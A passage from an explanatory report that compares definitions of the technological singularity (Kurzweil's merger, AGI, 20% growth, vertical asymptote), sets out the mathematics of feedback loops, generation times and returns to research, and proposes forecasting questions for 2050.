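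Only Type II has a vertical asymptote. Nordhaus's model with an elasticity above one is Type I because it leads to doubly exponential growth. Kurzweil's curve for computing has the same shape. People easily confuse the two types, partly because the same literature covers both. Aghion and colleagues cite Kurzweil alongside Good and Vinge for the idea of a singularity in finite time, then refer readers to Nordhaus for the economics.

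Trammell and Korinek add two milder possibilities. AI could raise the growth rate once and permanently, as the industrial revolution did, or it could even lower it. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* explains that the outcome depends partly on whether each further gain is harder to achieve than the last.

In a Type II economy with r equal to 2, the growth rate is one divided by the number of years left before the asymptote. It is 2% with fifty years left, 10% with ten and 100% with one. Such an economy would pass Nordhaus's 20% threshold only five years before its asymptote, whereas a Type I economy that passed the threshold would have no asymptote.

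Growth can be faster than exponential without leading to an asymptote, so the boundary between the types is less obvious than the blow-up equation suggests. In that equation, any growth faster than exponential does lead to an asymptote, but Ord shows that this follows from using a power of A. If the equation is instead dA/dt = k × A × log(A), each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the growth rate rather than multiplying it. The doubling times then shrink too slowly to produce an asymptote, and the curve is doubly exponential.

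This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Kurzweil preferred the same equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec because it has no asymptote. He found it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come "from a finite world".

### Feedback takes time

In the equations so far, every gain immediately speeds up the next one, but real feedback has delays. When a microphone is near a loudspeaker, the sound must travel back to the microphone before the speaker can amplify it again. At a distance of 30 metres, the volume would rise in steps about a tenth of a second apart. Similarly, a new AI model can't help build its successor until its training is finished, which may take months.

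Ord calls the time for one trip around such a loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether an asymptote is possible. Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. With instant feedback and one year as the unit of time, A reaches infinity after exactly one year. If each round takes a year, A is only 2 after the first year, then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million, and passes ten trillion in year six. But A is still finite in every year, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

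Ord's theorem gives two conditions for an asymptote when feedback comes in rounds:

- The generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time.
- The gains must add up to infinity over those rounds, though each gain may be smaller than the one before.

A curve has an asymptote if and only if it meets both conditions. Larger gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly.

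In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example that meets both conditions. Suppose that AI systems do all the work of improving the computers they run on. Each time the computers double in speed, the AI systems also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes half a year, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings are complete after four years.

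Solomonoff's example requires the doubling time to shrink to weeks, then to seconds, and then to less than anyone could measure. If no doubling could take less than three months, because a factory needs that long to make new chips, the first four doublings would still take 3.75 years. After that, computers would double in speed every three months, which is fast but only exponential. Five years from the start, they would be about 500 times faster than they were at first, and after ten years about 500 million times faster.

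Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Improvements to the software around an AI model can take seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to the current machines for printing chips could take decades. The quickest loops improve only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He sketches a plausible path in which AI capability first grows exponentially at a human pace, accelerates as AI takes over research, grows exponentially again at a much higher machine pace, and finally levels off.

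Li and colleagues reach a similar result with continuous equations. If research depends on the AI that was available a fixed time earlier, growth in their model is doubly exponential and has no asymptote, however short the delay.

Removing the asymptote makes the process mathematically less extreme but not necessarily slower. Two of Ord's examples show this when A starts at 1 and the first round takes a year.

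In one example, the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. Each round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. After four rounds, which take just over two years, A has more than 600 digits. But A's growth has no vertical asymptote, because the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity.

In the other, the generation times shrink very slightly faster, and each round adds a little less than the one before (1, then a half, then a third). This curve has an asymptote after about a hundred years, but A is only about 3 after two years and about 70 after fifty. For anyone worried about the speed of change, the curve that never reaches infinity is therefore far more worrying. Ord also points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up of AI research would fit a decade of progress into each year.

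### Could anyone see an asymptote coming?

Whether a quantity has a vertical asymptote depends on how it grows at every level up to infinity, but a record covers only the levels the quantity has already reached. A finite record therefore can't confirm or rule out an asymptote without a strong assumption about the form of the equation. Growth rates can keep rising without producing an asymptote. If capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability would still be finite at every date.

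In 1979 the political scientist Rein Taagepera published a model, which Sandberg also describes, linking population, technology and natural resources. In the model, population at first follows a hyperbola. If resources run out early, the population levels off and probably falls. If people learn to recycle in time, hyperbolic growth continues for a while longer. If the population becomes large while resources are still plentiful, growth becomes doubly exponential. The early record is similar in all three cases, and the population does not become infinite in any of them.

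Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about testing. They propose that AI companies measure how strongly the speed of improvement responds to capability, which amounts to estimating r from their own records. A result above one would be a warning, and a result below one reassuring. This evidence is useful, as Ord accepts, but it covers only the range the company has measured. A process's r can be 1.5 today and fall to 0.8 once the easy improvements run out, or the reverse. Measurements of AI progress are also noisy, and small differences in r near the threshold determine the outcome.

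Chance adds further uncertainty even if the equation is right. Li and colleagues model progress as separate improvements that arrive at random, but more often as capability rises. Their model gives a range of dates for the asymptote, with different probabilities, instead of a single date. They show that the uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to the time left. If each improvement raises capability by 10% and the power is 1.39, a value they use only for illustration, the standard deviation is about 14% of the expected remaining time, whether that is ten years or ten days.

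They also ask how many improvements an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady exponential growth. Even an ideal observer, who knew the starting rate and the exact time of every improvement, would need about 29 improvements of this size to keep the error rate at 5%. By then, on average, roughly two thirds of the time to the asymptote would have passed. With improvements of 1%, the observer would need about 130, but they would come faster, and only about two fifths of the time would have passed. Real observers see published papers and new models rather than every improvement, so they would do worse. The test also only separates exponential from hyperbolic growth, and it is even harder to tell hyperbolic growth from doubly exponential growth.

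### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

Whether a curve has an asymptote can also depend on what it measures. Suppose a machine repeats the same task, and engineers record how many tasks it completes per failure. A machine that succeeds 99% of the time fails once in 100 tasks on average, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time fails once in 1,000. If the machine becomes perfectly reliable on a certain date, the average number of tasks per failure becomes infinite on that date, but the success rate only reaches 100%, and nothing dramatic has to happen.

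Ord applies this to the time horizon, a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR estimates it can complete with a given success rate. It could in principle become infinite if the model stopped making mistakes on the kind of tasks METR uses. But that model might still be unable to learn continually or think creatively, and another might solve much harder problems with less computing power. An infinite time horizon would therefore not mean infinite intelligence, or even AGI on a strict definition.

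A vertical asymptote in a chart of AI progress could come from how the chart measures progress or from the progress itself. Physicists met both kinds of singularity in describing black holes. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description had a singularity at the black hole's edge, and it took decades to establish that this came from his choice of coordinates. The singularity at the center remained even with better coordinates.

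Some changes of measure don't affect the date of an asymptote. A chess rating, for example, is essentially the logarithm of a player's odds of winning. Choosing one over the other affects whether growth looks faster than exponential, but if the odds go to infinity on some date, so does the rating. The choice matters more when one measure has an upper limit and the other doesn't, or when one covers only a narrow part of what people mean by intelligence. Computing efficiency is a narrow measure, because unlimited computing power might still leave AI weak at work that nobody knows how to grade automatically.

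### What modellers mean by infinity

Hardly anyone who uses these equations expects a real quantity to become infinite. Sandberg lists nine meanings of "technological singularity" and notes that few people, if any, think infinite progress in finite time is plausible. He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who imagined infinite information at the end of a collapsing universe.

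Some economists therefore reject any equation with an asymptote. Sandberg quotes two who consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible and conclude that, among equations of the blow-up form, only the exponential one is plausible. He replies that this standard is too strict for a model. An exponential curve describes the growth of bacteria in a dish very well for a few hours, and nobody rejects it because the dish will eventually be full. A hyperbola could likewise be accurate for a while and then stop applying. Ord adds that a hyperbola that fits for only a short time could still cover a huge range of capability, because growth is so fast near the asymptote.

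On this reading, the date of an asymptote is the latest date by which the model must fail. The world population model failed well before its date of November 2026. The growth rate peaked more than fifty years before then, and the population dropped below the curve about thirty years before. Population growth slowed, which few people would call a singularity. The equation had no term for parents who wanted fewer children, so it couldn't be used to predict how the trend would end. Likewise, we couldn't infer from an asymptote in 2050 whether the trend would give way to a sudden leap, a steady climb at a high rate, a plateau or a collapse.

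## Why the definitions are not equivalent, and which one a forecast should use

The choice of definition matters because the four events need not happen together. World population followed a curve with a vertical asymptote for most of two thousand years, and the trend ended without superhuman machines, 20% growth or a merger of people and computers.

### Does one event imply another?

One event implies another if the first cannot happen without the second also happening, before or after it. The table shows the result of this test for every pair of events. "Kurzweil's merger" is the 2024 version, in which people extend their own minds millions of times over.

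| If this happens, must the other? | Kurzweil's merger | AGI | 20% growth | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's merger | Same event | No: the machine layers might think only as part of a human mind | No: the few people who can afford it might add little to output | No: a millionfold gain is finite |
| AGI | No: it can run in a data center with no link to any brain | Same event | No: it might cost more than the workers it could replace | No: each new generation may need some minimum time |
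| 20% growth | No: Nordhaus's model has only capital and labour in it | No: in his model, steadily improving computers are enough | Same event | No: output in his model is finite at every date |
| Vertical asymptote | No: the quantity might be one machine's tasks per failure | No: an AI could be perfect at METR's tasks and still unable to learn new skills | Yes if the quantity is output, otherwise no | Same event |

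AGI might not bring about a singularity under the other two definitions, though people readily assume it would. One reason is that it could be too expensive. Suppose an AGI costs $500 an hour to run and can do the job of an employee who costs $50 an hour. It meets the definition, but few employers would use it for that job, and output would barely change until the price fell. Even if AGI were cheap, a lack of power stations or permits could delay its use. Nordhaus reviews an earlier model of a robot economy, by Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, in which growth never explodes. In that model, robots are more likely to leave young workers and later generations worse off when people save little.

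A "no" in the table only means that the second event isn't certain. AGI could still make fast growth much more likely. In October 2025, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus gave a 58% chance of at least one year of 30% growth in world GDP in the 15 years after human-level AI (*If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow*, 2020). Another Metaculus question, *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), is about the gap between AGI and the first year in which world output is 25% above every earlier year. The median forecast has put that year three to four years after AGI, but forecasters give a 25% chance that it comes at least a year and a half before AGI.

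Growth could come first because it doesn't require machines that can do everything. In Nordhaus's simulation, workers still earn about a fifth of national income when growth passes 20%. A small country can pass the threshold without AI, as Guyana did in 2022, when offshore oil raised its output by more than 60%.

The one "yes" in the table follows from arithmetic. If output approaches infinity at a certain date, it is still finite a year before that date. As the date nears, output therefore exceeds any multiple of its level a year earlier, so annual growth passes 20%, then 200%, and eventually any other rate.

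This implication might give little warning of the asymptote. On the curves in the previous section, growth passes 20% a year five years before the asymptote if the power r is 2, but only six months before if r is 11. The implication also holds only if the economy stays on its curve. If r is 2 and the economy leaves the curve ten years before the asymptote, growth never exceeds 10% a year, and the economy reaches neither 20% growth nor the asymptote.

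### Yudkowsky's schools and Sandberg's survey

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, complained about such confusion in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He divided thinking about the singularity into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Change follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive |
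| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about the world after minds smarter than ours exist |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make still smarter minds | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process quickly creates superintelligence |

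The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky points out that the strong claims tend to conflict. Extending today's computing trend to 2099, past the arrival of AI smarter than people, contradicts both of the other schools. One holds that nobody can predict what such minds will do, which would include the chips they design. The other expects them to do research at machine speed, which should break a trend set by human engineers.

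Kurzweil's forecast has this problem, as Danaylov mentions in summarising the post. Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029 but dates the singularity by extending the trend in computing prices for another sixteen years, as if AI researchers would not suddenly change that trend. He could reply that the trend already includes help from better computers. That defence is reasonable if machines gradually take over from human engineers, but it is harder to maintain if AI takes over most of the research within a few years.

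Even the strong claim about an intelligence explosion doesn't require a vertical asymptote. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers 1.1 others and every round takes a month, the number of improvements per round roughly triples each year, which is only exponential growth.

The boundaries between the schools are debatable. Danaylov thinks Vinge belongs equally to the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools, because Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still better ones. The scheme also has no category for a growth threshold like Nordhaus's, which came later.

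Sandberg lists nine meanings of "singularity", including Yudkowsky's three. He separates the emergence of superintelligence from the intelligence explosion that might produce it. His other meanings include a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by growing complexity, and infinite progress. He labels each mathematical model with every meaning it fits. Kurzweil's law fits accelerating change and self-improving technology, while Solomonoff's model of AI research fits both of those and infinite progress. So even an accurate model wouldn't settle which meaning of "singularity" was the right one.

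One of the nine meanings places the singularity at the inflexion point of a logistic curve, where progress is fastest and starts to slow down, which is almost the reverse of the usual idea. D. J. LePoire's study of the history of physics, cited by Sandberg, puts the midpoint of that field's progress at 1925, so on this definition the singularity in physics happened a century ago. Yudkowsky objects that this kind of definition has no argument attached, and asks what makes the inflexion point interesting apart from its name.

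Sandberg's simplest model shows that superintelligence does not require accelerating progress. If machine ability rises by one point a year on a scale where all humans fall between 98 and 102, a machine that starts at zero spends 98 years below everyone, then passes the human range in four years and keeps improving. People would experience those four years as a sudden leap, although the machine improved at the same speed throughout.

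The choice of definition affects what evidence a forecaster can use. Charts of past progress can test a claim that a long-running process is speeding up. As Sandberg notes, they probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion, because the feedback that drives one may not have existed while people were collecting the data.

### One history, several dates

A hypothetical example shows how far apart the dates can be. In January 2035, a company completes an AI that does nearly all intellectual work as well as competent professionals. Until then, each generation of AI took a year to develop and did twice as much useful thinking per calculation as the one before.

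AI systems now take over the research. Each generation still doubles efficiency but takes 20% less time than the last (12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and so on). By December 2038, after seven generations, AI is 128 times as efficient as in 2035 and beats the best human minds in practically every field. Then the generation time stops falling, because nobody can train and test a new system in less than three months. Efficiency doubles four times a year until 2044, when the improvements begin to run out.

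The world economy changes more slowly, with growth rising from 3% a year in 2035 to 6% in 2050. People use AI by speaking and typing, and doctors use brain implants only to treat illness. Calculations per dollar double every sixteen months, in line with Kurzweil's recent trend.

| Definition | Date in this history |
|---|---|
| AGI | 2035 |
| Superintelligence | 2038 |
| Kurzweil's billionfold ratio, counting useful thinking | 2043 |
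| Kurzweil's billionfold ratio, counting raw calculations | About 2076 |
| Kurzweil's merger of minds and machines | None by 2050 |
| Nordhaus's 20% growth | None by 2050 |
| Vertical asymptote | None |

Both dates for the billionfold ratio are based on the same machines. The later date comes from the hardware trend in the section on Kurzweil. It falls about 30 doublings after 2036, when a year's new computers match all human brains.

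If the AI of 2035 gets as much out of each calculation as a brain does, and its later gains in efficiency also count, then by the end of 2038 efficiency has supplied seven of the 30 doublings and hardware about two. The remaining 21 arrive at nearly five a year and are complete in the spring of 2043. The date for reaching Kurzweil's ratio therefore shifts by 33 years depending on whether "intelligence" includes software. The later, hardware-only date also assumes that forty years of research by AGI and superintelligence leave the hardware trend unchanged, which is the assumption Yudkowsky criticised.

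The asymptote has no date, but an analyst in the autumn of 2038 could easily have given it one. Every generation so far would have taken 20% less time than the one before. If that pattern had continued, infinitely many generations would have taken a total of 60 months and finished before January 2040. Even with perfect data, the analyst would have been wrong, because they could not have learned from it that the generation time would stop falling at three months.

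At 6% growth, the world economy would double every 12 years instead of every 23. That would be a huge change, but the growth rate would still be less than a third of Nordhaus's threshold. Two historians in 2051 could therefore agree on all the facts but disagree about whether the singularity had happened in 2035 or hadn't happened at all.

### What each definition offers a forecaster

A good forecasting target is a dated event that outsiders can confirm has happened. Its date shouldn't move by decades when someone slightly changes the measure or the threshold, and people should learn the answer early enough to act on it.

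Kurzweil's definition has the advantage of describing what happens to people, which many readers care about. The record of computing prices is long and regular, so anyone can follow progress towards his ratio for decades in advance. A working link between a human brain and outside computers would also be visible. But the ratio needs an arbitrary threshold, and the date of reaching it depends heavily on what counts as intelligence.

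The merger is no easier to measure. Access to a million brains' worth of idle computers doesn't make a person a million times more intelligent, and nobody has proposed a test for when someone has become so. A forecaster interested in brain links would do better to ask about a specific ability, such as whether a person can do university mathematics with the link on that they can't do with it off.

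The mathematical definition doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold, because the equation gives the date. The equations also show which feedback loops deserve attention. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, and a fall in those times would be useful early evidence of an explosion.

The asymptote itself, however, cannot be observed, because no set of accounts can record an infinite output. This is true even of the harmless kind of asymptote, in the number of tasks a machine completes per failure. If a machine completes 10,000 tasks without a mistake, the usual statistical rule implies only that its true failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. More tests without a mistake would lower that limit but never bring it to zero.

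Dates for an asymptote can also come from very little data. Sandberg describes an equation that Gerald Hawkins based on five data points to date "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thought. Each interval between mindsteps is a quarter as long as the last, and the equation gives steps in about 2021 and 2045, then infinitely many more before the end of 2053.

Growth is much easier to check, because statistical agencies already publish the figures and a company can't meet the threshold by claiming that its product is intelligent. The 20% threshold is arbitrary, but growth rising as steeply as in Nordhaus's model soon passes other thresholds too.

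People with opposite views of AI have also agreed on the wording of growth questions. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager that included the philosopher William MacAskill on one side and the economist Benjamin Moll on the other. MacAskill's side wins if, by the end of 2033, US output per person rises within a year to at least 15% above its previous peak. The terms specify the official data series and which estimate to use in a close call, and they provide for a neutral arbiter if the agency stops publishing the figures.

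In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of Davidson's report on explosive growth for Open Philanthropy, the economist Anton Korinek asked "growth in what?" He pointed out that the definition of gross domestic product is human-centred. If AI systems built things for their own purposes and no human bought them, the official figures might not include that production.

The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, dealt with this by measuring world output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky wins if output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Caplan will even count factories that autonomous AI systems build in space. This closes one loophole but makes the result depend on Caplan's own judgement.

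The bet with Karnofsky also shows that a growth threshold can miss large changes. At 7.2% annual growth, far below 20%, output quadruples in twenty years. An AI catastrophe that halved the world economy would also be a drastic break in history, but a question about fast growth would resolve "no".

The most serious weakness of growth as a measure is that it lags. AI affects output only after firms buy the systems, reorganise their work and build new equipment, and the statistics appear later still. In the invented history, someone watching only the growth rate would see growth of no more than 6% in 2050, fifteen years after AGI.

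AGI is the better target for anyone who needs time to prepare. If machines do transform the economy, machines that can do people's work will probably come first, though the Metaculus answers show that this order isn't guaranteed. Governments and workers would want to know about those machines before the change appears in the national accounts.

AGI needs a written test, but the existing tests set very different standards. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) used an "adversarial" Turing test, in which the judges try hard to identify the machine. The machine's human opponent had to be in the top 5% of people and could consult experts on various topics. Such a test measures how well a machine can pass for a person, which isn't quite the same as how well it can do a job.

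The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI by the work it can do. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A majority of the institute's expert panel must agree that such an AI exists. The definition is very strict, because a single occupation in which AI falls short is enough to postpone AGI.

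Metaculus' AGI test includes robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that this makes the test too strict, because AI could do remote office jobs well before robots catch up. It also calls the test too loose, because an AI could pass without being able to work on long projects or produce new scientific insights. Survey answers shift with such details, so a forecast for "AGI" with no stated test is hard to use.

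Careful wording can reduce these problems, but no wording can make an asymptote observable or give Kurzweil's ratio a natural threshold. Someone who only wants a bet with a clear outcome should choose growth. A forecast of timing should use AGI as its main target and treat growth as a separate question, because AGI might not change ordinary life beyond recognition when it arrives.

### Two questions for 2050

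The AGI question could read: *By 31 December 2050, will independent examiners have tested a single AI system that does at least 90% of the tasks in at least 95 of 100 desk-based occupations as well as an experienced professional?* It needs several rules:

- The examiners draw the 100 occupations at random from an official list after the developer has submitted the system, so nobody can train it for those jobs in particular.
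- The standard is the median professional's work in 2025, which the examiners judge from archived examples. Professionals with ever better AI tools would otherwise keep raising the bar.
- At least a fifth of the tasks would take a person a month or more, and some require original research. None requires physical work.
- The system gets the instructions and documents that a new employee would get, but no other human help.
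- Running it costs no more than employing the professional.
- A majority of a panel named in advance, whose members have no financial interest in the result, decides by the end of 2051.

The requirement is 95 occupations out of 100 so that one unusual job can't decide the answer. The question also omits the Forecasting Research Institute's condition that the system be on sale, because a government might keep an AGI to itself, or a company might think it too dangerous to sell, and either could still let examiners test it. The question would miss an AGI that no outsider had tested, but without this restriction outsiders couldn't check the answer.

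The growth question could read: *In any calendar year up to and including 2050, will the world's real GDP be at least 20% above its highest level in any earlier year?*

Comparing output with its highest earlier level excludes recovery from a slump. If output fell from 100 to 80 and then returned to 98, it would grow 22.5% in the recovery year but still be below its earlier peak. Something similar happened in the third quarter of 2020, when US output grew at an annual rate of more than 30% but remained below its level at the end of 2019. The 2026 wager has a rule of this kind, as does Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020). *Explosive Growth Bet* sets the threshold for another of Caplan's bets, with Matthew Barnett, at 130% of the previous peak by 2043. Several years of slow growth can't add up to meet such a threshold, because the previous peak always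 includes the year before.

Measuring growth for the whole world excludes an oil boom in one small country. It also makes the test harder to pass than Nordhaus's, which he applied to the United States, because a few countries could grow at 20% while the rest lagged.

Total output is a safer measure than output per person. The parties to the 2026 wager agreed to count only human beings in the population, in case statisticians ever include AI systems, but output per person could still rise without any growth in production. For example, a disaster that killed a fifth of the population but left production unchanged would raise output per person by 25%.

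The question should name one official series, such as the World Bank's, and use the estimate available a year after first publication. Both years in the comparison must use the same method, so that a change in method can't create the growth. If the result is between 19.5% and 20.5%, or if the series no longer exists, an arbiter chosen in advance decides. What AI systems produce for themselves counts only if the official statisticians include it. This rule could miss a strange kind of growth, but it means the arbiter won't have to price goods that nobody buys.

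Even with these rules, using calendar years creates a small bias towards "no". If an economy started growing at an annual rate of 20% in July 2050, its average growth for the year would be much lower.

A forecaster who answers both questions should also give the chance that both events happen. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2050 is 60% and the chance of 20% growth by then is 15%. If fast growth can't happen without AGI, the chance of at least one is 60%, but if the two never happen together, it is 75%.

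## Whether human-level AI would speed up its own improvement

An AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work can also do AI research, so how soon superintelligence follows AGI depends largely on what happens once machines take over that research. Most people in this dispute expect some speed-up, because a company could run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones. They disagree about whether each advance would then bring the next one sooner or the speed-up would fade as good ideas became harder to find.

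### Returns to research

Most of the recent estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones developed for the whole economy:

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software (for example, how much useful work it does per calculation), E is the research effort going into it, and c is a constant. Doubling the effort multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort stays the same, each doubling of A divides its growth rate by 2^β.

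Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ and divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means that their ratio, r = λ/β, is above one. Economists call this ratio the returns to research. (This r is the ratio, not the power in the blow-up equation.)

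The table shows how strongly the results depend on r. In each row, β is 1.01 and software quality initially grows at a rate that would double it in 4.5 months.

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling compared with the last | Time until software is 1,000 times better |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 16 months |
| 1 | The same | 3.7 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 8 years |
| 0.46 | 46% longer | About 40 years |

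If AGI arrived in 2035, the thousandfold improvement would come well before 2050 in the first three rows but not in the last. The last row is the first row corrected for limited computing power, as discussed below. A forecaster interested in 2050 therefore doesn't need to know whether r is slightly above or below one, and it matters more whether r is far below one.

### Estimates from past progress

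The most prominent recent estimate is in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and 21 others, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist. Li and colleagues report its central values as 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which makes r about 1.39.

The value for λ implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising because, as Ord notes, λ is normally at most one, since people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The ratio λ/β is better supported than either number alone, because when research effort and software quality have both grown steadily, we can calculate the ratio from their growth rates but not λ or β separately.

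The working paper builds on estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r in two ways. The first compared the number of published papers, as a measure of research effort, with the growth of software efficiency in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimate was above one in all three fields. According to *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* (Dong Jing, 2026), a Chinese news report on the working paper, the central estimates the paper cites for three fields range from about 1.2 to 1.9.

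The second method used the growth of one company, OpenAI, after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Each year, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model software roughly tripled. Ho and Whitfill gave computing about two thirds of the weight, in line with its share of research spending. Research inputs therefore doubled about 1.7 times a year and software efficiency 1.6 times, which gives an r of about 0.96. This method seems at least as reasonable as counting papers, but it puts r just below the threshold instead of above it.

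The uncertainty around each estimate is larger than the gap between them. Li and colleagues quote a 90% interval for r of 0.73 to 2.09, from one of the working paper's sources. Fitting a bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale to that interval gives a 74% probability that r exceeds one. That figure depends on the curve they chose, and they say it doesn't validate the interval.

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which today's language models use and which owe much to computer vision research. Counting OpenAI's staff and computers misses academic research that the company used. Academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than company ones, so including them would lower the measured growth of inputs and raise r. For output, they had only an average rate of software progress and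 had to assume it was constant, although reasoning models (which work through a problem in steps before answering) may have sped up progress.

The equation is also doubtful so far outside the conditions in which economists developed it. In Jones's setting, the number of researchers and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Chan and colleagues describe AI adding the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands who now work on the most advanced systems. If λ were 1.40, a thousandfold increase in effort would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, which would fit a year of research into roughly half an hour, too little time to train and test a large model. Ho and Whitfill likewise object that the equation doesn't limit how much research can happen in parallel, so enough researchers would deliver unlimited progress almost at once.

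A also does not measure intelligence. In these models AI becomes cheaper to run, so there are more copies of it, and Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". Infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that struggled to stay on topic, would have contributed little to research. AI that also became smarter might contribute much more than the extra copies alone, so Ord regards the models as something of a lower bound. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so a model of intelligence might instead give a lower r.

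### The seventeen-month illustration

Using their central values, Chan and colleagues calculate that the first doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months, and each later one about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take 17 months and leave software 512 times better, with progress about eleven times as fast as at the start. According to Dong, the paper describes this as a tenfold speed-up after about a year and a half, so that a year of today's progress would take about five weeks. The calculation applies only if AI research is fully automated and returns stay at their past level.

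Li and colleagues put the same values into the continuous equation, which blows up after 16.65 months. This matches the earlier "about 17 months" only by coincidence, because the earlier calculation counts nine doublings and the continuous equation includes infinitely many. The result also depends on what the starting figure of 4.5 months means. Li and colleagues set the initial growth rate to one that would double software in 4.5 months if it stayed constant. Because the rate rises, the first doubling takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months instead, the equation blows up after 19 months.

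Li and colleagues state that their numbers are illustrations and "not empirical forecasts of AI development". Chan and colleagues likewise treat the infinite value as the point where the model breaks down. Changing the inputs within reason moves the date a lot:

- Software efficiency that triples every year doubles about every 7.6 months. Starting from that pace, the blow-up comes after 28 months.
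- If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but the blow-up would take 33 months.
- If the company permanently assigned half of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety, the blow-up would take 44 months.
- If progress came in random jumps that each doubled software quality, the date would fall anywhere from 10 to 32 months in nine cases out of ten.

Uncertainty about r matters more than any of these. On the curve that Li and colleagues fitted, there is a 26% chance of no blow-up. If one occurs, the median wait is again 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

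As in Ord's theorem, a fixed delay in the loop removes the blow-up. The table uses the delayed equation of Li and colleagues with a three-month lag. It also uses their assumption that software quality was flat for the three months before the start, which slows early growth.

| Months since AI took over research | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Feedback without delay | Feedback with a three-month delay |
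|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 26 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 12 | 4,100 | 9 |
| 24 | 40 | no value | About 50 |
| 36 | 256 | no value | About 4,800 |

At 16 months, software is only about nine times better with the delay, compared with thousands of times better without it. For more than a year and a half, the delayed process would make less progress than a plain exponential, but after three years it would be far ahead. Delay therefore removes the infinite value and postpones the explosion, but progress still accelerates very quickly if r stays at 1.39. Chan and colleagues accept that physical limits must eventually push r below one.

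### Do computers and experiments limit the speed-up?

AI researchers learn mostly by running experiments, which need computers as well as people. A million AI researchers sharing today's laboratory computers would spend much of their time waiting for results. The calculations above omit this constraint because they count only thinking as research effort.

Ho and Whitfill show how large the correction could be. Suppose 1% more computing always adds about two thirds of a percent to research effort, and 1% more labour adds one third. If AI multiplies the labour while the stock of computers stays fixed, only a third of the feedback remains. The figure that must exceed one is then r/3, so the central estimate falls from 1.39 to 0.46, and even the top of the quoted interval falls to 0.70. The feedback loop would die out, and the thousandfold improvement in software would take about 40 years instead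 of 16 months.

This version still allows unlimited progress from unlimited labour. Many economists think the two inputs are harder to exchange than that, which in the terms of Nordhaus's model means an elasticity of substitution below one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works out the effect with the formula

pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computing^ρ)^(1/ρ)

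written here with equal weights. The number ρ is negative when the inputs are hard to exchange. With ρ = −0.2, which is an elasticity of about 0.83, the labour term shrinks to nothing as labour grows, and the pace can never exceed (½)^(−5), or 32 times its starting value. Forethought puts the limit at about 30, even for an endless supply of superintelligent researchers. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit would be a mere doubling.

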